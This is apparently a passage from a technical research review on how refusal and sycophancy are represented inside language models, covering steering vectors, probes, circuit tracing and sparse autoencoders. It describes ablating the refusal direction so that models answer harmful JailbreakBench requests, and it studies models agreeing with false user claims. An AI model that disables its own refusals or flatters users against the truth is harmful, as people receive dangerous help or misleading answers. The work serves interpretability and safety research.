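This is better evidence than the arithmetic experiment because both rates could move in either direction. Each vector mainly changed its own kind of agreement, which a single agreement vector wouldn't do. But the effects were small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment. With the sycophantic-agreement vector subtracted, the model still agreed with misinformation in 45% of its replies.

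In the other benchmark, SYCON-Bench, a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. The benchmark records the turn, from 0 to 5, at which the model first fails to challenge the user. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made this happen 0.26 turns earlier on average, while adding the genuine-agreement vector made it happen only 0.02 turns earlier. Both vectors also made the model reverse its position more often, and here the increases were much closer, at 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither measure covers agreement with true claims, so the test can't show whether the sycophantic-agreement vector also affects genuine agreement.

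Vennemeyer and colleagues computed new directions from SYCON-Bench's own replies, so the results suggest that a similar separation exists in natural conversation, but not that the template directions also work there. Together, the two benchmarks make it unlikely that the separation is only a product of the templates. The separation could still come from combining agreement with truth, because both benchmarks define sycophancy by whether the user is wrong.

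### Facts and opinions

Opinion questions avoid the problem with truth because they have no correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim but accepts it after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's view after the user objects.

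Baez and colleagues wrote 3,000 conversations of each kind with the help of a language model, and drew every objection from the same ten phrases, such as "No, that's not true." The models then wrote their own replies. Another model labelled the replies, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 88% of a sample. For each model and each kind of sycophancy, they kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies.

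They then trained probes and computed mean-difference vectors on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. In the table, probe scores are AUROCs, and steering scores are the largest changes in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
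| Opinion probe, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with factual vector | 68 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with opinion vector | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with opinion vector | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with factual vector | 82 | 19 |
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

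Gemma therefore appears to use much the same direction for both kinds of sycophancy, while Llama's directions are largely distinct. Shared wording could explain part of Gemma's result. Baez and colleagues give examples of Gemma's sycophantic replies, which include "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" on a fact and "You're right to push back." on an opinion. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, almost as well as the probes. In Llama, it scored 0.88 and 0.84. Baez and colleagues didn't test whether this classifier also transfers between facts and opinions, which would show how much of the probes' transfer comes from wording.

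Pandey found that the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with cosines below 0.14, although many of the same attention heads contributed to both. This matches the Llama result but doesn't clearly match the Gemma one. Pandey recorded activations before the model replied, so the vectors couldn't include an apology.

Probes can tell two behaviours apart even when the behaviours have nearly the same direction. Baez and colleagues also trained probes that distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in both models, including Gemma, where the steering vectors were nearly parallel. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports a similar result in Gemma-2-9B, using system prompts to elicit warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoiding forms of agreement. Probes separated the three forms perfectly, yet all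 three shared a dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to each form changed the model's output by less than 7%.

### What a reduction in sycophancy has to mean

If agreement, flattery and opinion-matching are partly separate, a model could stop endorsing false claims and still flatter its users or adopt their opinions. A lower score on one behaviour therefore wouldn't show that the model is less sycophantic overall. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of their judgement.

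In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced both kinds of sycophancy more with separate vectors than with one combined vector. The lowest rates with separate vectors were 9% for facts and 7% for opinions, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector. Some of this advantage may come from having two steering strengths to adjust instead of one.

A lower score can also mean that the model agrees less with everything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by presenting Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Steering with the difference between disagreement and agreement reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, and by 14% on true statements, from similar starting rates. With a more neutral prompt and weaker steering, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. The topics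 where the model endorsed both sides were mostly matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, so steering may have had a larger effect on them partly because they involved opinions rather than facts.

Reducing sycophancy may make a model worse at accepting corrections, even if it still agrees with true statements. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported factual sycophancy in each of two open models. This made the models less sycophantic, but also less likely to correct their own wrong answers when a reliable source supplied the right one. Prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. Researchers who report reduced sycophancy should therefore specify whether they reduced agreement with false claims, opinion-matching or flattery, and show that the model still agrees with users who are right and accepts well-supported corrections.

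## Does the model use these directions on its own?

The experiments described so far mostly show that adding or removing a direction controls refusal or sycophancy, but an intervention can change a behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. To learn whether models use these directions without intervention, researchers have traced which components write them and which respond to them, and measured how much of the behaviour depends on them.

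### How an intervention can mislead

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing part of an activation can alter the output by activating a dormant pathway, which could affect the output but normally doesn't. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first varies with the prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second is copied to the output by later layers, but it is 0 for every prompt. If one prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0), the output is 0 for both.

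An experimenter now replaces the second prompt's component along the diagonal, (1, 1), with the first prompt's. The activation becomes (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The diagonal also distinguishes the two prompts, so it passes both the reading test and the steering test. Yet it plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour, because the second entry never changes without intervention.

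Replacing the whole activation exposes the problem, because the second prompt's activation becomes (1, 0) and the output stays at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses cases where intervening on part of an activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it, which is an effect the network doesn't produce by itself. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, but the residual direction they validated also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

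A steering vector can also be unnaturally large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Qwen model examples of verbs in the present and past tense, and a Llama model examples of English words and their Spanish translations. They scrambled the pairs, then used steering vectors to restore the correct behaviour. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change that unscrambled examples cause at the same layer. The vectors had almost no effect when shrunk to that typical size, and neither did copying in the model's own activation from the unscrambled prompt at that one layer and token.

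So these vectors didn't work by recreating the model's normal state at that point. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, and neither task involved refusal or sycophancy. The objection about size applies less to a difference-in-means direction, because adding it once moves the average activation by exactly the gap between the two sets of examples. But this holds only at the layer and position where the experimenter measured the gap, and steering usually changes many other positions too.

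### Edges and circuits

The residual stream makes each component's input a sum of earlier components' outputs, so researchers can treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge is one component's contribution to a later component's input. A circuit is a set of edges that accounts for some behaviour.

Testing a circuit requires two runs, a "clean" one with the effect of interest and a "corrupted" one without it. The experimenter keeps the clean values on the circuit's edges and uses corrupted values everywhere else. The ablation test does the opposite, corrupting only the circuit. If m measures the effect, then:

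faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

necessity = [m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Suppose m is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted one. If the circuit alone gives 4, its faithfulness is 90%. Researchers often call a circuit faithful if this score is at least 85%. If ablating the circuit gives 3, its necessity is only 20%, which means that other edges can produce most of the difference in m without it.

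A model has too many edges to test one by one, so experimenters usually estimate each edge's importance. They multiply the change in the edge's value between the two runs by the gradient of m, averaged over several steps from the corrupted run to the clean one. They then build a circuit from the edges with the highest scores.

A circuit found by comparing two runs explains the difference between them. If the runs differ only in whether someone added a steering vector, the circuit explains how the vector's effect travels through the model. The model might use the same edges or different ones when it refuses without steering.

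### How refusal steering spreads

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared steered and unsteered runs in this way in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Refusals are many tokens long, so they gave both runs the same partial reply at each step and compared the most likely next token in each. They ignored steps where these tokens were the same.

Between 8 and 11% of the edges after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect, while the remaining edges recovered almost none. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors for the same layer. The cosine similarities among the three vectors in each model were 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Each vector also worked well through the others' circuits. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the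 effect.

Directions that look quite different can therefore control refusal through the same later steps. The test is somewhat biased towards that result, because Cheng and colleagues trained the two other vectors partly on replies they had generated with the mean difference.

They then tested which parts of the later layers steering depends on. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it copies from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it copies. At each step, they stored the scores from a run without steering and reused them in the steered run. This weakened steering by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the values in the same way weakened it by 64%, and removing the vector from the inputs to the MLPs weakened it by 45%. Refusal steering therefore mostly changes what the heads copy, and hardly depends on changing which tokens they copy from. Sycophancy steering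 may differ, since the heads that Genadi and colleagues steered were those that attended most to the user's objection.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated what each head outputs in direct response to the steering vector, and decoded it with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it makes more likely. For one head in Gemma, the results included words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when the steering vector itself decoded to nonsense. The examples are suggestive, but Cheng and colleagues picked them from each head's top 20 tokens.

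Cheng and colleagues ranked the entries of the steering vectors by their estimated effect on the output and set the least useful to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of the entries removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Even removing 40% at random weakened them only slightly, so the signal is spread redundantly over many entries.

### Which components write the refusal direction

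In steering, the experimenter supplies the vector, so steering can't show where the model's own refusal signal comes from. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They examined each component in the layers before the point where they measured the refusal direction. They took the difference between its mean outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much of that difference lay along the refusal direction.

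Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the direction in every model. Most MLPs made smaller contributions, and two in Qwen3-4B wrote against the direction. These measurements come from unedited runs, so they are good evidence that the models produce the direction on their own.

Siu and colleagues then removed the direction from the outputs of selected components instead of from the whole stream. Removing it from 28 to 48% of the components produced 88 to 101% of the usual effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, removing it from all the other components did almost nothing. In Mistral Small and Qwen3-4B, doing so still had some effect, so these two models write the direction more redundantly.

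Siu and colleagues needed about half of the vector's entries to keep nearly the full effect, far more than Cheng and colleagues. They chose entries by size rather than by estimated effect on the output. That choice explains only part of the difference, because Cheng and colleagues could discard about 80% of the entries even when they ranked them by size. The rest may be because Siu and colleagues removed a direction, whereas Cheng and colleagues added a vector.

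*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports similar evidence for a direction shared by refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of knowledge. In all three models tested, ablating the five attention heads most aligned with this direction reduced its presence more than ablating random heads did. According to the paper, this doesn't establish a complete circuit.

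### Restoring the refusal coordinate

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they looked for one circuit that produces an activation's coordinate along the direction and another that carries the effect of steering from there to the output.

For refusal, the corrupted run used a harmful prompt with the refusal direction projected out at every layer. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges was enough to rebuild the coordinate at layer 15, with 98.84% faithfulness and 93.90% necessity.

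In a separate test, they took the 3,000 edges with the highest scores, without requiring them to form complete paths from the input. The model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts normally and 20.3% after they ablated these edges. They also measured the log-odds that the reply would begin with a refusal, which fell from 4.943 to −9.734. Restoring only the coordinate at layer 15, at every token of the prompt, raised the log-odds to 4.099:

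[4.099 − (−9.734)] / [4.943 − (−9.734)] = 94.2%

Restoring one number per token recovered nearly all of the lost refusal signal. Ablating random sets of edges left the log-odds near their original value.

The corruption removed only the refusal direction, so everything else that changed before layer 15 was a side effect of that removal. This makes the result less surprising. It shows that the side effects hardly mattered once the coordinate was restored, but not that harmful and harmless prompts differ in only one way that matters for refusal. Testing that would require replacing a harmful prompt's coordinate with a harmless prompt's, or replacing everything except the coordinate, and comparing the results. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this kind of test only for sycophancy.

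They also found that the layer of the refusal direction is a convenient place to split the computation. Joining the 699-edge circuit to a separate 10,000-edge circuit for the later layers gave a faithfulness of 85.61%. A search for a single circuit with complete paths from input to output needed 21,605 edges to match that. But the first half passes the whole activation to the second at layer 15, so this comparison doesn't show that the coordinate along the refusal direction is enough to carry the information.

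### Why sycophancy is harder to trace

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared replies under instructions to be sycophantic with replies under instructions not to be. They took one direction at layer 15 from the end of the prompt, and a persona vector at layer 20 averaged over the reply. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 100.

On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions. Steering with the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering with both closed 74.9%. Neither direction alone had the full effect of an instruction, even though each intervention shifted its coordinate by twice the gap that the instructions create. Their combined effect was nearly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they overlap little. But the interventions also differed in layer, in which tokens they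 changed and in whether they affected the first token of the reply, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

The circuits that carry the effect of steering had 8,000 edges for refusal and 2,998 for sycophancy, only about 4% of the candidate edges in each case. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the average sycophancy score when the model was steered against each behaviour.

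| Condition | Refusals (%) | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4 | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| Steering only through the circuit | 9.4 | 39.4 |
| Steering only through random edges | 98.4 | 79.7 |
| Steering with the circuit ablated | 98.4 | 80.0 |
| Steering with random edges ablated | 7.8 | 37.0 |

The two behaviours look alike on this test, but the earlier half of the process differs. A connected circuit needed 16,451 edges to rebuild the prompt coordinate for sycophancy with at least 85% faithfulness, compared with 699 for refusal. For the response coordinate, the largest circuit tested had 14,656 edges and reached only 77%. The corruptions were different, so the edge counts are only roughly comparable.

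The instructions themselves act through a much larger part of the model. When the clean and corrupted runs differed in the instruction, without steering, ablating a circuit of 9,776 edges from input to output eliminated the sycophancy (101% necessity), but the circuit alone produced little of it (17% faithfulness). Even with 99,979 edges, faithfulness reached only 77%.

### How much of natural sycophancy the direction carries

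The most direct test in the study measured how much of the difference between the two instructions passes through the response coordinate. For each question, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal one. They calculated

M = average log-probability of the sycophantic answer's tokens − the same average for the normal answer

M was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the other instruction, a shift of 0.3968. They then ran the model under the sycophantic instruction, but at each token of the answer they replaced part of its layer-20 activations with values from the run under the other instruction.

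| Part replaced | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| The response coordinate | 29.73% |
| Everything orthogonal to it | 48.51% |
| The whole activation | 80.80% |

The first two figures add up to 78.24%, not 80.80%, but the totals don't have to match. Each row is a separate experiment that starts from the same sycophantic run, and later layers can combine the two parts non-additively. If sycophancy required both parts, replacing either one would remove all of it, and the figures would add up to 200%. If either part were enough, replacing one would remove nothing, but replacing both would remove all of it. So we can't attribute 29.73% of sycophancy to the direction and 48.51% to the rest of the activation.

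Even replacing the whole activation didn't remove all of the shift, probably because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu replaced it only at the answer's tokens. Later layers could still use the prompt's tokens, which contained the sycophantic instruction.

The direction matters more here than the phrase "less than one-third" suggests. It is one dimension out of 3,584, and replacing it had more than half the effect of replacing all the others. The model does seem to use this direction, but it also relies considerably on other dimensions.

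One reason may be that the rating prompt grouped excessive agreement, praise and validation as sycophancy, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for agreement and praise. A single average over such replies would probably miss part of each. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu suggest that sycophancy may need several dimensions, but their experiments can't determine how many.

The 29.73% for sycophancy also shouldn't be compared with the 94.2% for refusal, because the sycophancy figure is a share of the difference between two ordinary instructions, while the refusal figure measures the repair of damage the experimenters had done to the refusal direction. The sycophancy was somewhat artificial, since the model was instructed to be sycophantic. A model that gives in to a user's opinion without such an instruction might do so through a different mechanism. We also can't tell from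 one model how general either result is.

### Where a user's opinion takes over

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy without instructing the model to be sycophantic. Seven models of similar size answered multiple-choice exam questions, either alone or after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. That average includes questions that a model couldn't answer anyway.

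To see where the opinion took effect, they applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the scores of the four answer letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. From about layer 16, the model began to favour the correct answer when the question was asked alone and the user's answer when the prompt included the opinion. With the opinion included, the user's answer dominated by about layer 19.

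With an opinion in the prompt, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so "overridden" is not quite the right word. But the model could have represented the correct answer in another form, because the logit lens detects only information that the final output step can already use.

Wang and colleagues tested causation by copying activations between the run with the user's opinion and the run without it. They chose the layer where the decoded predictions differed most. They report this as about layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another, and they used layer 32. Inserting the activation from the plain question reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the opposite swap made Llama sycophantic on questions with no opinion. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, and copying an activation after the last one comes close to copying the answer itself. The swap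 is therefore weak evidence of where the opinion took effect. A swap at layer 19 would have been a better test.

They also found that the user's claimed expertise changed the sycophancy rate by at most 4.4%, and that the activations for beginners and experts largely overlapped. But *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* reports that on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B deferred more as the apparent authority behind a wrong hint rose, and a late layer erased the correct answer more thoroughly. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Expertise may matter more in medicine, or its effect may depend on how the prompt presents the source.

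Pandey offers evidence that the model detects a user's mistake even when it agrees with the user. In each of 12 models, many of the attention heads that responded most strongly to a user's false claim were also among the most responsive to false statements in general. Setting these shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated claims hardly changed. The heads therefore seem to make the model less likely to agree with a false claim. This is compatible with the logit-lens result, because a signal that the user is wrong need not favour any particular answer letter.

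The signal can also remain after training that reduces sycophancy. Between versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Llama 70B, Meta's updated training cut the sycophancy rate in Pandey's test from 39% to 3.5%, but the overlap between the two sets of heads fell only slightly. Training may have changed how later components respond to the signal. At this size, though, disabling the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because other components can replace them.

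Noël's *Belief Without Justification* instead traces sycophancy to a few dominant directions in a single MLP weight matrix, in 10 of 11 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Both accounts could be right if the MLP acts on the heads' output. Testing this would require intervening on both in the same model and checking whether changing the MLP blocks the effect of changing the heads.

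## Can a sparse autoencoder rebuild the refusal direction?

If an SAE splits activations into meaningful parts, a few of its latents should be enough to rebuild the refusal direction, and their meanings might explain what the direction contains. Published results seem to disagree about whether this works, in large part because the studies measure different things. One group found that an SAE trained on web text rebuilt the direction poorly, while another reported close matches for 11 kinds of refusal.

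### Measuring how much of the direction survives

The most direct test recomputes the direction from the SAE's output. The experimenter replaces every activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and takes the mean difference as usual:

r_SAE = average of x̂ on harmful prompts − average of x̂ on harmless prompts

Since x is the sum of x̂ and the SAE error e, whatever r_SAE misses is a difference between errors:

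r − r_SAE = average of e on harmful prompts − average of e on harmless prompts

Errors that are the same on both kinds of prompt cancel out, so how well an SAE reconstructs activations may not predict whether it preserves the direction.

r_SAE is also a weighted sum of decoder directions. Each latent's weight is its average strength on harmful prompts minus its average strength on harmless ones, so the weights show which latents contribute most.

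In the earlier three-dimensional example, the harmful mean was (3, 2, 1), the harmless mean was (1, 1, 1), and r was (2, 1, 0). Suppose that an SAE's reconstructions average (2.5, 0, 1) on the harmful prompts and (1, 0, 1) on the harmless ones. Then r_SAE is (1.5, 0, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with r. Cosine similarity ignores length, so researchers also use the relative squared error:

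‖r − r_SAE‖² / ‖r‖²

Here it is 1.25 / 5, or 25%.

In another test, the experimenter ignores the strengths that the encoder assigns, picks k latents, and finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of their decoder directions as close to r as possible. For r = (2, 1, 0), suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With only (1, 0, 0), the best fit is (2, 0, 0), and the remainder, (0, 1, 0), has 20% of the squared length of r. With both directions, the fit is exact.

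Rebuilding the refusal direction from k decoder directions is an informative test only when k is small. If activations have 1,024 entries, any 1,024 linearly independent decoder directions can rebuild every vector, and most dictionaries contain many more directions than that.

The simplest test looks for the single latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with r. In the example it is (1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0.89. That sounds like a near match, yet this latent leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained. In general, the best multiple of a vector with cosine c leaves a share of 1 − c²:

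| Cosine similarity with r | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 51% |
| 0.85 | 28% |
| 0.89 | 20% |
| 0.97 | 6% |

None of these measures shows whether the missing part affects the model's behavior, so testing that requires an intervention. If later layers responded only to the second entry, for example, the latent with direction (1, 0, 0) would have no effect on refusal, whatever its cosine.

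### An SAE trained on web text and one trained on chats

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied all three tests to Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which has half a billion parameters. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the network. For one they used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and for the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chat models. The two SAEs had identical settings, including a ReLU design, 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. They placed the web text inside the chat template as if a user had sent it, so both training sets contained the template's markers.

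They began with the standard measures of SAE quality. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when it runs on the reconstructions.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

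Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but the web-text SAE still explained three quarters of the variance on chats. These measures average over all tokens, so a failure confined to the end of harmful requests barely changes them.

The two SAEs differed much more on the refusal direction, which Kissane and colleagues computed at the last token of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The direction recomputed from the chat SAE's reconstructions had a much higher cosine similarity with the original and a much lower relative squared error than the one from the other SAE, even though the chat SAE used fewer active latents per token.

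For the second test, they ranked the latents by their contribution to the recomputed direction, r_SAE, took the top k, and fitted new weights. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. Fewer might have been enough with a better ranking, because the latents that contribute most to r_SAE are not necessarily the ones that best represent r.

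They then searched a sample of about 4 million tokens of chat for the text that most activated each SAE's top three latents. A positive contribution means the latent was more active on harmful prompts.

| SAE | Latent | Contribution | Where it is most active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 25840 | 1.55 | Template markers after a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chats | 16770 | 0.92 | The same, often after sexual requests |
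| Chats | 11816 | −0.79 | Template markers after a harmless request |
| Web text | 9542 | 1.18 | Template markers, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web text | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks and some markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | 12276 | −0.84 | Template markers after a harmless request |

Judging by the chat latents, the direction combines signals for the end of a harmful request with the absence of a signal for the end of a harmless one. The web-text SAE has a similar latent for harmless requests, but its two latents with the largest positive contributions to the direction have no clear connection with refusal. Kissane and colleagues describe these interpretations as shallow and possibly wrong.

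In the single-latent test, the chat SAE's best latent, 25840, was much closer to the refusal direction than any latent in the web-text SAE. It was also the largest contributor. The closest web-text latent, 25271, was not among the top three contributors. It was active mainly on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so Kissane and colleagues think it represents references to harm in general. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast between a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a refusal signal at the template markers.

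### Does the closest latent affect refusal?

Kissane and colleagues took the latent closest to the refusal direction in each SAE and ablated its decoder direction at every layer and token, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablating the chat SAE's latent reduced refusals more than ablating the web-text SAE's latent, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself.

A slight advantage on 100 prompts in one small model is weak evidence that a latent works better than the mean difference. It plausibly could, since the mean difference also includes other contrasts between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics. Kissane and colleagues read some of the replies to check that the model still worked, but they didn't score the replies for safety or test the edited model on other tasks. They note that a model this small often gives incompetent answers to harmful requests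 after it stops refusing.

The test also used the SAE's decoder but not its encoder. Ablating a decoder direction removes everything along it, including contributions from other latents and from the SAE error. The result shows that the chat SAE's dictionary contains a direction that affects refusal, but not that the latent is active exactly when the model is about to refuse.

Kissane and colleagues found this latent by comparing the SAE's whole dictionary with a refusal direction they had already computed from labelled prompts. Someone without that direction would have had to recognise latent 25840 among 32,768 others from the text on which it is active.

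### Training data mattered more than the model

The two SAEs differed only in their training text, but an SAE also depends on the model that supplies the activations. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained two more SAEs on the base version of the same model, one on web text and one on chats. They tested all the SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

The SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats rebuilt the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text. It also had a latent closer to the direction. Training on chats therefore helped more than training on the chat model, which the SAEs would later be used to interpret.

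This may not hold for every model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, the same researchers had found that the refusal direction already affects refusals in the base version of this Qwen model, so the direction was there for an SAE trained on the base model to learn. In LLaMA 1, where ablating either direction did not stop the base model's refusals, the choice of which model to train the SAE on might matter more.

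The chat SAE's advantage did not depend on having refusals in its training data. Kissane and colleagues trained another SAE on about 100 million tokens from only the users' side of the conversations, and it still rebuilt the direction better than the web-text SAE, which was trained on four times as much data. Their explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so there is little benefit in using one of an SAE's limited number of latents to represent them.

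Training on more specialised data might not always help. When a reader asked about training an SAE only on examples of refusal, one of the researchers guessed that it would split refusal into many niche latents, because it would have few other concepts to learn.

Kissane and colleagues present the study as an interim report. They tested one small model and one SAE design, and trained a single SAE for each combination of model and data. They did not vary the sparsity penalty or the random seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The problem may not be specific to Qwen, because Krzyzanowski had earlier found that the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B was spread over many latents of a public SAE that had not been trained on chats.

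An SAE trained on web text can still learn something related to refusal. He et al., whose SAEs were also trained on web text, report that selected latents can steer Qwen3 models towards refusal. But they chose latents that were active while the model processed a prewritten refusal beginning "I'm sorry", and they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases like this. A latent for apologies, learned from ordinary prose, could pass this test without resembling the refusal direction, which comes from tokens before the reply begins.

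### Close matches for 11 kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues used existing SAEs to test whether their 11 refusal directions are different mixtures of the same latents, which might explain why the directions had such similar effects under strong steering. For Gemma-2-9B, they used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

They first ranked the latents for each kind of refusal. A latent's score was the share of refused harmful prompts on which it was active minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active, measured at the token just before the reply. For each prompt, they then kept only the top-ranked latents and added up what those latents contributed to the activation:

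v = sum over the selected latents of (strength on this prompt × decoder direction)

Finally, they computed the cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction for that category and averaged it over prompts. The averages ranged from 0.85 for the safety category of the CoCoNot benchmark to 0.97 for questions that treat the model as a person. The average for help with crimes was 0.95.

These cosines are high for vectors with thousands of entries, but the reconstructions are incomplete. A cosine of 0.85 leaves 28% of the squared length unexplained, and 0.97 leaves 6%. The CoCoNot safety category had a standard deviation of 0.21, so the match must have been much worse for some of its prompts.

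### Why the two results need not conflict

Kissane and colleagues asked how few latents could represent the direction, while Joad and colleagues asked whether selected latents jointly point along it. An SAE can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a refused prompt equally activates ten latents with perpendicular decoder directions, and r is the sum of those directions. The latents' joint contribution then has a cosine of 1 with r, but each latent alone has a cosine of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, and leaves 90% of r's squared length unexplained. The high cosines are therefore compatible with Krzyzanowski's finding that the direction is spread over many latents.

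Joad and colleagues steered with the top ten latents but don't say how many they used in the reconstruction test. If they used ten there too, the refusal direction is fairly sparse in these SAEs, but a high cosine would be less impressive if they used several hundred.

The two measures also compare different quantities. Kissane and colleagues subtracted the average reconstruction of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, so they compared one difference with another. Joad and colleagues compared a contribution on a single refused prompt with a difference between averages. Averaging over prompts first might raise the cosine by cancelling details specific to each prompt, while including every latent might lower it.

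Their ranking can also miss latents that matter, because it is based on how often a latent is active and not on how strongly. A latent that is active on every prompt, but twice as strongly on harmful ones, would score zero despite contributing to the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues ranked latents by average strength, which would include such a latent.

Joad and colleagues don't report the same cosine for randomly chosen latents or for the full reconstruction, so it is hard to tell how much their selection of latents contributed. In their steering experiments, adding the average decoder direction of the top ten latents made Gemma refuse 65 to 100% of harmless prompts at the highest strength, depending on the category, compared with an intended 50% without steering. Random latents, used as a control, had much weaker effects.

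The remaining differences are in the models and the SAEs. Gemma-2-9B is about 18 times the size of Kissane and colleagues' model, and the Gemma SAEs use the JumpReLU design. Applying both measures to the same SAE would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures, but nobody has done this.

### Do different refusals share the same latents?

Joad and colleagues conclude that all kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, because the cosines are high and the rankings overlap. The cosines don't establish this, because the latents are selected separately for each category to match that category's own direction.

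The reconstruction cosines do limit how similar the two mixtures of latents can be. The XSTest direction and the direction for incomplete requests are about 94 degrees apart. Their categories have average cosines of 0.97 and 0.85 between each direction and its reconstruction, or angles of about 14 and 32 degrees. Two reconstructions at those angles must be at least 48 degrees apart. So if the two kinds of refusal use the same latents, they must use them in quite different proportions.

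The evidence for overlap is also inconsistent. For each of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents out of 16,384. They report that 893 latents in layer 20 appear on all 11 lists. But in their table of pairwise overlaps, the lists for XSTest and for CoCoNot's safety category share only 767 latents, so no more than 767 can be on all 11. The other two layers they examined have the same contradiction.

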